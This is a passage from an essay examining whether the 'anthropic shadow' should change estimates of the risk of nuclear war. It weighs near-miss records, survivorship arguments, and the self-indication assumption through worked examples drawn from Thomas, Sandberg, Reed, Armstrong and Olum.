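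Ćirković and his co-authors also sum their formula over every possible number of disasters to get the chance that anyone survives. The sum simplifies to (1 − αβ)^N, which is s in the running example, but they do not divide by it when they update their beliefs. They take survival for granted in their one-event model but count it as evidence in their many-event model, so the shadow follows from one section of the paper but not from the next.

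This result is less decisive for nuclear war than for volcanoes, because the number in dispute is w, the chance that a near miss becomes a war. If Jacob does not know Gemma's habits, ten heads without a bark are good evidence that she seldom barks. By the same calculation, ten near misses without a war give odds of 28.9:1 for the safe world. But someone who takes survival for granted divides by s, which contains both c and w, so the two no longer separate. The algebra therefore cannot settle the matter, and Thomas also needs a reason to count the silence as evidence when a bark would have killed Jacob.

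### Jack, Jill and the net

He finds it by adding a second planet. Earth has one person in each generation, and before each generation there is some chance of an eruption, which may end life there. Jack is the latest Earthling. He finds some eruptions in the geological record but no fatal one, because he would not exist if there had been one. Mars has a parallel series of generations with no risk of extinction, and Jill is Jack's contemporary there. She studies Earth's history to learn how often eruptions happen.

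Jill could have found that life on Earth had ended, so for her the absence of a fatal eruption is ordinary evidence. The only difference between her case and Jacob's that might matter is that eruptions affect how many people ever live and coin flips don't. Thomas sets this difference aside on the principle that people in normal situations should match their beliefs to the known chances.

He then compares Jill with Jack. Each can know that both exist, which generation they belong to, and everything that has happened on both planets. The only important thing they can't share is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Whatever the true rate of eruptions, someone with all their shared knowledge could be either of exactly two people, and Thomas thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. So finding out which one you are can't be evidence for one rate over another. If Jill should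 be confident that the rate is close to the observed frequency, so should Jack.

The obvious objection is that Jack could not have found that Earth had been destroyed. Thomas answers that Jack did not know this in advance. Before he learned which planet he was on, he might have been a Martian for all he knew, and he has the same evidence as Jill that Earth survived, which is that someone is on it. More generally, what you should believe depends on the evidence you have, and it does not matter in itself that you could hardly have had different evidence.

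A Martian historian who read about our ten near misses would reach odds of 28.9:1, and we could not point to any fact she had overlooked. This seems to me a strong argument, but Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the paper online, pointed out that under SSA it works only if the reference class treats Jack and Jill alike.

Thomas also explains why the usual analogy for the shadow, a fishing net, is misleading. Someone who uses the net learns that it has large holes and that it caught only large fish. Given the large holes, the catch is no evidence about small fish. But the holes themselves may be evidence. If you know that the net was made to hold every fish in this pond, its large holes show that the pond has no small fish. In Jack's case, the large holes correspond to the fact that life has lasted until his generation, which is more likely if fatal eruptions are rare.

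Survivorship bias also depends on how the subjects were selected. A researcher who looks for ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about heart attacks from the fact that none of them has had a fatal one, because he picked people who had survived. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had lived to a hundred, he would have learned a great deal. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), a paper about life elsewhere in the universe, explicitly requires reasoners to take account of how they were selected from a pool of possible observers.

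### Where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong

None of this shows that the 2010 calculation is mistaken. If eruptions occur before half of all generations and people survive one in ten of them, survivors will find eruptions before only about one generation in eleven. But it is a mistake to conclude from this that survivors who find eruptions before one generation in eleven should multiply that frequency by 5.5.

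Some invented planets show why. Take 100,000 planets where the chance of an eruption before each generation is 1/2, and another 100,000 where it is 1/11. An eruption leaves survivors one time in ten on either kind. This is what happens, on average, over eleven generations:

| | Chance of eruption 1/2 | Chance of eruption 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Planets that still have people | 139 | 39,100 |
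| Of these, planets with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Among planets that still have people, a single eruption in eleven generations is about four times as common on the dangerous kind (39%) as on the safer kind (10%). That comparison alone would favour the dangerous kind, but planets of that kind are about 280 times less likely to still have people. Together, the two ratios favour the safer kind by a factor of about seventy, the same factor by which one head in eleven flips favours a coin that lands heads one time in eleven over a fair coin.

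For a given true rate, survivors see fewer eruptions than that rate would suggest. But for a given number of observed eruptions, the most likely true rate is the observed one. These claims don't conflict, because the first is about what people on a certain kind of planet will find, and the second is about which kind of planet someone with a certain finding is probably on.

Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect. A negative result from a good medical test is strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but a doctor who was almost certain beforehand that the patient was ill may still think so. Jack's long survival makes him almost certain that eruptions are rare, and the number of eruptions then raises his estimate only to the observed frequency. A longer record strengthens both effects equally, so it adds no support for an anthropic shadow.

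At Q = 0 Jack finds no eruptions, and Thomas says Jack should be confident that the rate is close to zero. Jack's estimate will probably be slightly low, because no rate can be below zero, but the same is true of someone who estimates a coin's chance of heads after seeing it land tails a thousand times in a row.

The figures in the table are hard to dispute if both kinds of planet exist. The answer is harder to determine if every planet is of the same kind and we don't know which, or if there is only one planet. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* began as an argument about a universe with a hundred worlds at low risk of nuclear war and a hundred at high risk, before its author turned to the harder case.

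### Two other attempts at a correction

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to correct for survivorship when estimating the risk of natural disasters that could destroy the whole planet. These include vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light. They argued that the Earth's survival for four billion years does not rule out even one such disaster every 10,000 years on average, because observers always find themselves somewhere that has survived.

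Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that the selection effect does not bias, and used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions would last long enough for observers to appear on later ones. They calculated that observers would have less than a 5% chance of being on a planet that formed as late as ours if the average time between disasters were less than 2.5 billion years, so they ruled out anything shorter with 95% confidence.

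Thomas objects that this approach takes the existence of observers as given and counts only the additional evidence from the date. The existence of observers shows that there was no vacuum decay here in 13.7 billion years. The chance of that is e^(−13.7/τ), where τ is the average time between disasters in billions of years, and it is below 5% unless τ is at least 4.5 billion years. The uncorrected estimate is therefore more reassuring than the corrected one, and Thomas considers it right because it uses all the evidence.

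The formation date also gives no information about the risk from asteroids or nearby exploding stars if these strike planets at a constant rate. Such disasters can only sterilise a planet that already exists, as Kent (2005) pointed out in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, so a planet that formed late is as likely to last long enough for observers as one that formed early. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in an earlier draft and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay. They also say that their limits do not cover nuclear annihilation.

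The other study is closer to the nuclear case because it uses the length of time humanity has survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, surviving 200,000 years is about a million times less probable than at a negligible rate, so they consider that rate almost certainly too high. Their estimate excludes the risk from nuclear weapons, which our ancestors never faced.

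They then test whether survivorship could have misled them. Early humans could not date fossils or study their own past, so perhaps anyone able to estimate the extinction rate was bound to find a long history behind them. To account for this, they model how long a species takes to develop that ability, and calculate the likelihood of each extinction rate given that the species survives that long.

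If the ability to study the past could arise by chance at any time, the correction is small. Even if the ability is extremely unlikely to arise in any given year, the strictest limit rises only by a factor of about 1.2, because in a world where humans usually died out quickly, the few who learned to study their past would mostly have done so early and would see a short history. The correction is large only if the ability takes a fixed time to develop. The likelihood is then e^(−μ(t − τ)), where τ is now that fixed time, and if τ is close to 200,000 years, survival is almost no evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, because it would mean that humans could survive against odds of 200 million to one but could not have learned to write a little sooner.

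Thomas thinks that even the small correction is a mistake. We know that humanity has survived for 200,000 years and had become able to study its past by the end of that time. The probability of both is the uncorrected survival probability, e^(−μt), multiplied by the chance of having become able to study the past by then. That chance does not depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when extinction rates are compared, and the uncorrected limits stand.

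For nuclear war we do not have to choose between them. People were able to think about nuclear risk in the first year after 1945, and they did. That makes τ zero in the formula that Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors use, so their correction vanishes and the absence of nuclear war during the Cold War counts in full as evidence. To keep the anthropic shadow, you would have to take for granted that people are alive now, eighty years on, and not merely that at some point there were people who could ask the question. That is a much narrower assumption, and it needs a separate justification.

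### Guns, jars and many planets

Toby Crisford had made the central objection to the shadow on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. In his version of the barking dog example, each catastrophe on a planet might permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People under a blue sky will, on average, have seen fewer catastrophes than the true rate would predict, but correcting for the colour of the sky would not improve their estimates of the risk.

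He then asked whether it matters that the alternative to a blue sky is death, and imagined a game of Russian roulette with two guns. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. A player who keeps the same gun for a second round has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds. A player who switches has about one chance in a thousand, because switching guarantees a turn with the gun that almost always fires. Yet if survival were no evidence about which gun you had picked, you should not mind which one you used for the second round.

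The commenter Jonas Moss at first defended the anthropic shadow, arguing that we must condition on our existence because we can never observe anything outside it, and that intuitions about roulette are a poor guide to probability. After working through the two-round version, Moss conceded that it is incoherent to treat existence as certain when estimating the risk and as uncertain when deciding what to do. Moss later disowned the original argument.

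Thomas's working paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, set off a similar exchange in the comments when Rose (2024) posted a link to it on the same forum. Will Howard objected with another game. A player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and a red ball means extinction. After many rounds the player may either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% risk of extinction. Everyone who gets that far has seen only green balls, so they will all decide that red balls are rare and draw again, however many the jar holds. Howard thought this showed that survivors reason badly. He then wrote a simulation, found that drawing again was the better strategy, and withdrew the objection.

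The survivors from the dangerous world are misled by their record, but he had missed how few of them there are. In the running example, suppose a thousand players draw from a jar with 2% red balls, like the safe world, and a thousand from a jar with 30%, like the dangerous one. After ten rounds, 817 of the first group and 28 of the second are left. If all 845 draw again, about 25 die. If they all distrust their record and take the 10% risk instead, about 85 die.

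The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different difficulty. Most planets can't support life, and the fact that ours does is no evidence that such planets are common. Alexander asked why selection should spoil that inference but not the one about catastrophes. Another commenter, Trammell, replied that our long survival is evidence that the Earth is hospitable, in its atmosphere and in how rarely supervolcanoes erupt, but not that other planets are. Trammell's answer also applies to nuclear risk, because that is a question about this planet.

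Alexander was not wholly persuaded. Crisford had found one way to preserve the anthropic shadow, by supposing that there are very many inhabited planets and that your reference class contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history as you. With enough planets, some will have survivors at that point however great the danger, so finding yourself among them is no surprise. Crisford thought this class strange and hard to define outside a toy model, but Alexander thought it no stranger than much else in anthropic reasoning.

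Trammell's example shows how strong an assumption the anthropic shadow requires. Suppose that the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10, that the world lasts at most two years, and that you find yourself in the second. Under SIA, and under SSA with the usual reference class, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 36%, just as it would if the risk were of rain and the first year had been dry. To keep it at 50%, you would have to assume that a year was picked at random first, and then a world from among those with someone alive in that year. Trammell doubted that anyone holds such a view, but accepted, after Finnveden raised it, that SSA with a reference class tied to the present moment would probably be equivalent.

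## What the number and pattern of near misses adds

The list of near misses is evidence about the risk of nuclear war even for someone who takes survival for granted. There could have been two near misses or thirty instead of ten, and they could have come at other times or gone further before they stopped. The list's value as evidence depends on whether survivors of a dangerous world would find a different list from survivors of a safe one.

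### A random walk between peace and war

Sandberg models this by adapting the work of Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who compared estimating the failure rate of nuclear deterrence with estimating that of a reactor design that has not yet failed. In the model, the world is at one of several levels of tension, from total peace to serious crisis, and at each step it moves at random to a calmer or tenser level. Nuclear war is the level beyond serious crisis, and a world that reaches it has no observers and stays there. Sandberg takes only the worlds that have not reached nuclear war and compares how often each move occurred in their past with its true probability.

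Survivors see a calmer history than the true chances would lead them to expect. When Sandberg made moves towards safety and towards danger equally likely, at 50% each, survivors saw more moves towards safety, because the worlds that kept drifting towards crisis were the most likely to have ended.

A version with three levels (peace, tension and crisis) shows roughly how large the effect is. At each step the world is equally likely to become calmer or tenser. If a world at peace would become calmer, it stays at peace. If a world in crisis would become tenser, it goes to war with chance w and otherwise stays in crisis. The true chance that tension gives way to peace is 50%. Survivors with a long history find that it did so in 50.5% of the steps that began in tension if w is 2%, 57% if w is 30%, and 69% if w is 100%. The more likely a crisis is to lead to war, the more survivors' history differs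 from the true chances.

The distortion is also greater for the distant past, because a move towards crisis in 1962 has had decades to end in war, while one made last month has had almost no time. In the three-level version with w at 30%, survivors see the latest move out of tension lead away from crisis 50% of the time, which is the true rate. The figure rises to 54% for the move before it and 57% for moves in the distant past.

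Sandberg concluded that the risk of nuclear war, already unsettling, may be higher than estimates suggest. He added that nobody can tell how much higher, because that depends on the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and no surviving history includes that step. The distortion he describes is real, but anyone who counts survival as evidence has already allowed for it, as Thomas argued about eruptions.

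### Ten near misses or five

The same distortion affects the number of near misses in the running example. Without any wars, both worlds would average ten near misses in 80 years. But in the dangerous world each near miss ends 30% of the histories that reach it, so the survivors come mostly from the quieter histories. Given survival, the chance of a near miss in any year is

c(1 − w) ÷ (1 − cw),

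which is 12.3% in the safe world and 9.1% in the dangerous one. Over 80 years, survivors of the safe world expect 9.8 near misses and survivors of the dangerous world 7.3.

The table shows how different numbers of near misses would change the odds of the safe world against the dangerous one, and the yearly risk of war averaged over the two. Unlike the conditional likelihood, the joint likelihood counts survival as evidence.

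| Near misses seen | Odds, joint likelihood | Yearly risk | Odds, conditional likelihood | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 2.0% | 1:17.4 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 5.4:1 | 0.80% | 1:3.2 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 28.9:1 | 0.37% | 1.7:1 | 1.6% |
| 15 | 156:1 | 0.27% | 8.9:1 | 0.60% |

On either reading, each additional near miss shifts the evidence towards the safe world. Someone who counts survival as evidence treats each one as a test that the world passed. Someone who takes survival for granted reasons that a long list would be unusual in a world where near misses often kill everyone. On this second reading, a list of nine or more favours the safe world and a shorter one favours the dangerous world. Five near misses favour the safe world by 5.4:1 on the first reading and the dangerous world by 3.2:1 on the second.

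So the world may be safe despite a long list of near misses, or dangerous despite a quiet past. If you knew that false alarms and confrontations should have produced about ten near misses, and you found none, you might wonder whether yours was one of the few histories in which nothing had a chance to go wrong.

### What if nobody knows how often near misses should happen?

That reasoning depends on knowing c, the chance of a near miss, from some source other than the list. The running example sets c, but nobody knows its real value. Suppose c is 1/6 in the dangerous world instead of 1/8. For survivors, the chance of a near miss in a given year is then 12.3%, exactly the same as in the safe world. Survivors in both worlds would have the same probability of seeing any given number of near misses, although 82% of histories survive in the safe world and 1.7% in the dangerous one. Someone who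 takes survival for granted could not tell the two worlds apart by counting near misses.

A longer list of near misses might even raise the estimated risk for someone who refuses to count survival as evidence. With uniform priors on both c and w, one near miss every forty years would imply a yearly risk of war of about 15%, and one every eight years about 22%. Both figures are implausibly high after eighty years without nuclear war, but this person can't use those years to lower them. The joint likelihood avoids this problem because it separates c from w.

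The missing figure, c, has to come from outside the list of near misses. Engineers can get some idea of it by measuring how often radars and computers fail, and by counting routine false alarms too minor to have led to war.

Another way is to borrow a value for w. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022), a paper mainly about climate, takes one from industrial safety, where there are about 50 to 100 near misses for every accident. Turchin counts around 15 publicly accepted nuclear near misses in 75 years, well short of 100, and infers that survivorship has distorted the record only a little. One near miss every five years and one war per hundred near misses would mean a nuclear war about every 500 years. If only half of the near misses are public and one in fifty leads to war, the interval falls to 125 years.

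The chance of surviving all the near misses is 86% on the first set of assumptions and 55% on the second, so survival would not have taken much luck in either case. But the ratio comes from industrial accidents, and there is no strong reason to expect soldiers and presidents to fail at the same rate as valves and plant operators.

### Sandberg's test of the shadow

Sandberg tried to compare the real incidents with his model by setting the dates of near misses against the number of nuclear warheads in the world. He described the result in a podcast interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). When arsenals were small, a war would have left many people alive, but at their peak it might have left nobody. If selection were strong, survivors would find few near misses from the years with the most warheads, because most histories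 that came close to war in those years would have no one left to study them.

Sandberg found roughly the opposite, with plenty of near misses at the height of the Cold War, and concluded that the selection effect was "relatively mild". Based on the long peace alone, he had put the risk of nuclear war at between 0.1% and 1% a year, and he thought that correcting for selection would probably not even double it. This surprised Wiblin, who had expected a long list of near misses to make the risk look worse. Wiblin suggested that the last step to war must be very rare, because people refuse to launch even after an alarm, and Sandberg agreed that this was a good way to see it. He sees Petrov's false alarm in 1983 as slight evidence that we are safer than we thought.

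The running example suggests that this is a weak test. Over the twenty most dangerous years, survivors of the safe world would expect about 2.5 near misses and survivors of the dangerous world about 1.8. A difference of less than one incident is too small to tell the worlds apart. The test also assumes that c was much the same throughout, but there were probably more alarms when more weapons were on alert and governments were more hostile. Near misses would then cluster at the height of the Cold War even if selection had removed many of them.

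Sandberg was cautious too. He called the result a very weak update, thought the chance of a mistake in this kind of argument was tremendously high, and said he would not take it to disarmament talks in Geneva.

The paper Sandberg was describing does not seem to have been published. Turchin lists it as *Nuclear war near misses and anthropic shadows*, a manuscript that Sandberg, Snyder-Beattie and Armstrong were preparing in 2018, and in 2022 he described it as unpublished. Without it, nobody else can check which incidents Sandberg plotted or how he decided what counted as an incident.

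### Do the close calls mean that many worlds were destroyed?

Reed (2022) interprets the list in nearly the opposite way from Sandberg. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* starts from an argument for the existence of God. If gravity had been slightly stronger or weaker, stars and planets suitable for life might never have formed, so some people conclude that someone designed the universe for life. A common reply is that there may be many universes with different laws, and living things can only find themselves in one that allows life. Reed argues that anyone who accepts this reply should treat the long nuclear peace the same way. If there are many versions of the Earth, people will mostly find themselves on one without a nuclear war, however well or badly deterrence works.

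Reed uses four incidents: the confrontation over the submarine B-59, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and two accidents with American weapons. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs crashed in North Carolina, and both bombs were partially armed when they left the aircraft. In September 1980 a wrench fell eighty feet onto a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas. The missile exploded hours later, and its nine-megaton warhead landed a few hundred feet from the site's entrance.

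Nobody knows how likely each incident was to lead to war, so Reed gives each a 50% chance, which makes the chance of getting through all four 6.25%. To allow for other dangers, Reed then assumes a 95% chance of a global nuclear catastrophe before 2020, one that would kill 95% of the population. Even then, about 51% of the people alive in the 2020s, counted across all the worlds, would live in a world that had avoided it.

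The arithmetic is right, but the destroyed worlds in it come from its assumptions, not the historical record. Reed offers the coin flips and the 95% figure for the sake of argument. In the forum version, Reed is only about 60% sure that most worlds with nuclear deterrence have suffered a catastrophe by now. The coin flip for B-59 also relies on the popular but doubtful account of Arkhipov's veto.

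The number of near misses is evidence against the idea that each was a coin flip. Suppose the running example had a third world with the same c but w at 50%. Its survivors would expect only about five near misses in 80 years. Someone who takes survival for granted and sees ten should favour the safe world over this one by 5.9:1, and someone who counts survival as evidence should favour it by 837:1. Reed's inference can work only if we have no independent information about c and also don't count survival as evidence.

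Reed also argues that a run of luck is easier to believe if there are many worlds, just as ten heads in a row are less surprising if ten million people are flipping coins. But the number of people flipping only makes it less surprising that somebody gets ten heads, not that a particular person does. Philosophers call this mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy, after a gambler who walks into a room, sees a double six and concludes that the dice must have been rolling for a long time. They disagree about whether it is still a mistake when only the lucky can observe the result. Even if it is not, many worlds would make it easier to accept that we survived by luck, but would not make it more likely that we needed luck to survive.

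Reed makes a better point about deterrence, which people often credit for the long peace. Deterrence gives a government a strong reason not to strike first, but it does much less to restrain an officer who believes the other side has already struck, because it depends on that officer being willing to retaliate. So deterrence alone can't explain why false alarms did not lead to war, and someone who thinks w is very low needs another reason, such as checks between the alarm and the launch. Reed accepts that the details of the incidents could supply such a reason, and cites Hellman's view that a study of deterrence should identify the sequences of events most likely to end in catastrophe.

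### Evidence that survival filters little

Some of those details are almost free of survivorship bias, because people would have been around to record them whatever the outcome. Accidents with nuclear weapons are the clearest example. *Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings* counts 32 accidents that the Pentagon recognises as "Broken Arrows", its name for the worst kind, and notes that unexploded bombs still lie in swamps and on the seabed off American coasts. None of the accidents caused a nuclear explosion.

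Reed assumes that an accidental nuclear explosion in America would have led to a global catastrophe, so few people could have found one in their past. But if some accidental explosions would not have led to war, some survivors should remember them. Suppose that each accident had a 50% chance of causing a nuclear explosion, and that half of these explosions would have started a war. A third of the accidents that survivors know about would then have involved a nuclear explosion, and the chance of 32 such accidents without a nuclear explosion would be about two in a million. Even if nine in ten explosions would have started a war, that chance would be only 5%.

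The coin-flip assumption can therefore hold only if almost any accidental explosion would have led to war. At Damascus the missile exploded more than eight hours after the wrench fell, so the Air Force had plenty of time to know what was happening. American commanders would probably have recognised a single explosion at a silo in trouble as an accident, though they might have been less calm if this had happened during the Cuban missile crisis.

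Survivors only know about near misses that stopped, but how far each one got is also informative. Suppose that four equally reliable safeguards stand between an alarm and a war. Each must fail 38% of the time for w to be 2%, and 74% of the time for w to be 30%. The last safeguard would have stopped about one in thirty of the near misses that survivors know about if w is 2%, and about one in seven if w is 30%. Selection doesn't distort this pattern, because all of these incidents left people to study them. Survivors could estimate how reliable the safeguards were from the proportion of near misses that each one let through, and use that to estimate w without counting their survival as evidence.

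Some real incidents reached the last safeguard or came close to it. Reed reports that three of the four safety mechanisms on one of the North Carolina bombs failed, and that a single switch prevented an explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an alarm that nearly sent nuclear-armed fighters into the air from Volk Field in Wisconsin. In the version Sandberg told in the interview, someone drove a jeep out to block the aircraft.

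These stories don't show that such incidents were common, because historians and journalists are more likely to notice an alarm that a man in a jeep stopped than one that a technician dismissed within a minute. A fair sample would include the dull incidents in military logs, many of which are secret. The method also assumes that the last safeguard is as reliable as the others, and Sandberg's problem applies here too, because nobody has observed the final move to war. A president who must decide whether to retaliate may be much more or much less careful than a computer.

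Conventional wars give some evidence about that final decision. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons, although neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had any. A few nuclear strikes in those wars would probably have left most of the world alive, so survivorship explains little of why they didn't happen. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Those wars stopped well short of nuclear use, and a limited exchange in either would also have left many survivors.

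This is good evidence that leaders are reluctant to use nuclear weapons deliberately, even when they are losing or have little to fear from retaliation. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do in the few minutes after a warning of incoming missiles, when they might think they no longer had a choice.

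## The answer under the self-indication assumption

Details about safeguards and earlier wars can improve an estimate of w, but we can't use them to determine whether our own survival is evidence. In the running example, the odds for the safe world are 28.9:1 if it is and 1.66:1 if it isn't. Under SIA, our survival is evidence, so the odds are 28.9:1, the same as if we ignored observation selection effects.

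### Counting the observers

Under SIA, you first weight each world by the number of observers you would expect it to contain, then consider your own position and the record. For simplicity, we can start with people alive today and assume there are eight billion of them if no war has happened and none if one has. The expected number is eight billion times the survival chance s, which is 6.5 billion in the safe world and 0.38 billion in the dangerous one. The odds are therefore already 17.4:1 in favor of the safe world before you look at the record.

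Then you read that there has been no nuclear war. Anyone alive in either world was certain to read this, so the odds in favor of the safe world stay at 17.4 to 1. You also read about ten near misses. Survivors of the safe world are 1.66 times as likely to find this as survivors of the other world, so the odds rise to 17.4 × 1.66, or 28.9 to 1.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow are therefore right that a living person learns nothing from the absence of nuclear war in the history books. But under SIA, that person has already gained the same evidence from being alive. Conditioning on survival divides the joint likelihood by the probability of survival, s, and weighting by the number of observers multiplies it by s again, which restores the joint likelihood.

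People who lived before the dangerous period or will live after it are observers too. If we ignore those who lived during it and count the earlier people as one unit, the expected total is 1 + rs, because r more units follow only if there is no war. This table shows both steps for several sizes of future population. "Our position" means being among the first people after the 80 years.

| r in the safe world | r in the dangerous world | Odds from counting observers | Odds from our position and record | Final odds |
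|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.08:1 | 26.9:1 | 28.9:1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.74:1 | 16.7:1 | 28.9:1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 17.1:1 | 1.69:1 | 28.9:1 |
| 100 | 1 | 79:1 | 1:2.7 | 28.9:1 |

The last row takes into account that a world where near misses often become wars probably won't last long afterwards. Living so early in history is then evidence for the dangerous world, as in the doomsday argument, and it is strong enough to outweigh the record of near misses without war. But the self-indication assumption has already favoured the safe world by 79:1 for having more observers, so the final odds don't change.

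Under the self-indication assumption, the total number of observers, T, doesn't affect the result because it cancels. We weight each world by T, and the chance that a random observer in that world has exactly our evidence is E/T, where E is the expected number of people with that evidence. The product is E. Every history that matches ours contains the same eight billion people today, so E is proportional to the joint likelihood of the near misses and our survival.

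It follows that SIA needs no reference class. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, illustrates this with a coin toss after which God creates ten humans on heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees count as observers, tails starts with a hundred times the weight of heads, then loses that advantage because only one in a hundred observers on tails is human. If they don't count, the odds are even from the start. The probability of heads is one half either way, so you don't need to decide whether chimpanzees count as observers.

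The number of planets also cancels. Out of a million planets like ours, about 109,000 would have people who remember ten near misses and no war after 80 years if w is 2% on every planet, and about 3,800 would if w is 30%. So 29 times as many people are in our position if w is 2% than if it is 30%.

If safe and unsafe planets both existed, hardly anyone would deny that you were probably on a safe one. The controversial step is to draw the same conclusion when only one of the two worlds is real. Turchin calls these the weaker and stronger interpretations of SIA. Only the stronger one gives an answer for a single planet with a single history. Under it, you treat people who would have existed in the other world just like people who do exist.

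A commenter in an online exchange about humanity's record with nuclear weapons showed the same cancellation for wars that leave some survivors. Suppose that a competent humanity has a 70% chance of coming through unharmed, a 20% chance of losing 95% of its people and a 10% chance of extinction, and that for an incompetent humanity the 70% and 10% are swapped. The expected populations are 71% and 11% of the full number, so your existence favours competence by 71:11. You then learn that everyone survived. Given that you exist, the probability of this is 70/71 if humanity is competent and 10/11 if it is not. The final odds are therefore 7:1, which is also the ratio of 70% to 10%.

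### Armstrong's argument about the Cold War

Armstrong's *Anthropics made easy?*, an online post, opens with a true-or-false question: is the fact that we survived the Cold War evidence that it was less dangerous? Armstrong put this to seven people at or around an effective altruism conference, and five of them got it wrong. The answer is true, and the proof is one line of Bayes's rule:

P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) ÷ P(survival).

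Survival is by definition more probable if the Cold War was safe than it is on average, so survival raises the probability that it was safe. In the running example, the average chance of survival is 43%, and the probability that the Cold War was safe rises from 50% to 95%.

Armstrong thinks that people go wrong by concentrating on another true statement, that if we are having this conversation, humanity survived, however dangerous the Cold War was. Survival does have probability 1 for anyone in the conversation, but the question was how likely it is that the Cold War was dangerous.

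A commenter on the post pointed out that the proof needs the chance of survival as judged before the danger. For people who look back afterwards, that chance is 1 in both worlds, and the proof yields nothing. The commenter sided with Armstrong, arguing that people who look back have already taken their survival into account and can't expect to learn from it again. This is a good answer to people who agree that they learned something from surviving. A determined defender of the anthropic shadow would say that they never did, and the proof doesn't address that objection. SIA does, because under SIA you might not have existed.

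In the rest of the post, Armstrong proposed a general method of updating on the fact that a being like you exists somewhere and ignoring how many there are. He later marked everything after the Cold War argument as obsolete. In the comments he concluded that no theory of anthropic probability works when a person has exact duplicates, and that such cases are a matter for decision theory.

The Cold War argument is better off without that method. In a large enough universe, someone exactly like you would almost certainly exist whether or not near misses were dangerous. Under that method, your survival would then be no evidence of how dangerous they were, and the anthropic shadow would return. Under SIA, the number of people like you matters, and it is still 28.9 times as large if the safe world is real.

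Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, makes the narrower claim that, where there are no exact duplicates, SIA gives the same update as an outsider would make on learning that you exist. The next post in the series, *Non-poisonous cake*, gives an example in which a coin is equally likely to be fair, biased towards heads or biased towards tails. Someone tosses the coin and covers it, you eat a cake, and then you uncover the coin and see tails. If the biased coins land on their favoured side three times in four, the chance of tails on the next toss is now 7/12.

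Then you learn that if the coin had landed heads, the cake would have been poisonous and you would have died before you could look. Tails was therefore the only result you could have seen. But if many people played this game and the survivors all tossed their coins again, 7/12 of those tosses would land tails. A survivor who ignored the first toss because of the poison would put the chance of tails at one half, and would lose money betting on that estimate.

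### Why count people who might never have existed?

Few people would accept SIA only because it gives a convenient answer about nuclear war. The idea that you are more likely to find yourself in a long-lived species goes back to the philosopher Dennis Dieks, although Dieks has strong reservations about SIA itself, according to Ćirković. The philosophers Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock defended the idea in 1999.

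Olum offers the fullest early defence. Suppose an experimenter has a large pool of volunteers, each waiting alone. She tosses a fair coin and puts ten volunteers in numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. If she picks them at random, you are a hundred times as likely to be picked on tails. Finding yourself in a room should therefore make you 99% sure of tails, and seeing that your room number is ten or lower should return you to even odds. If she had instead promised you a place however the coin landed, being in a room would give you no evidence about the coin, and a number of ten or lower would make you 99% sure of heads.

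The doomsday argument needs something like the promise that you will get a room however the coin lands. The experimenter can't promise this to everyone, because only ten people get a room on heads. On tails, at least 990 of the people in the rooms must have started with different information from yours. The random version treats everybody alike, and Olum thinks our own existence is like that, unless you believe that you in particular had to exist.

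Taking survival for granted in the nuclear case likewise means assuming that you were bound to be alive in the 2020s, even if the world was so dangerous that only one history in twenty-one got that far. It is hard to think of a reason why this should be true, though people sometimes feel this way about their own existence.

In another of Olum's arguments, God flips a fair coin and creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. Under SIA, the probability of heads falls smoothly towards zero as the smaller number does. Without SIA, and before you look at your room number, the probability stays at one half as the smaller number falls from ten billion to one, then drops to zero when no one is created on heads. It would be strange for removing the last person to change the probability so much when removing the others did not change it at all.

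SIA also makes the answer independent of facts that seem irrelevant to it, such as whether there is life in regions of space that can never affect us, as the example with a million planets shows. Without SIA, our chances of avoiding a disaster would depend on whether such life exists, because the doomsday argument can fail if there are many civilisations elsewhere and we should therefore expect to be in one of the long-lived ones.

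These arguments support treating possible people like actual ones, but they don't show that the ordinary answer requires SIA. Thomas, who used the Jack and Jill example to defend the joint likelihood, prefers not to rely on SIA. He notes that evidence from one's own existence could be just strong enough to keep our beliefs in line with known chances, but thinks it would be unfortunate if we needed a theory of how strong that evidence is before we could reason in the ordinary way about coins.

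### The presumptuous philosopher

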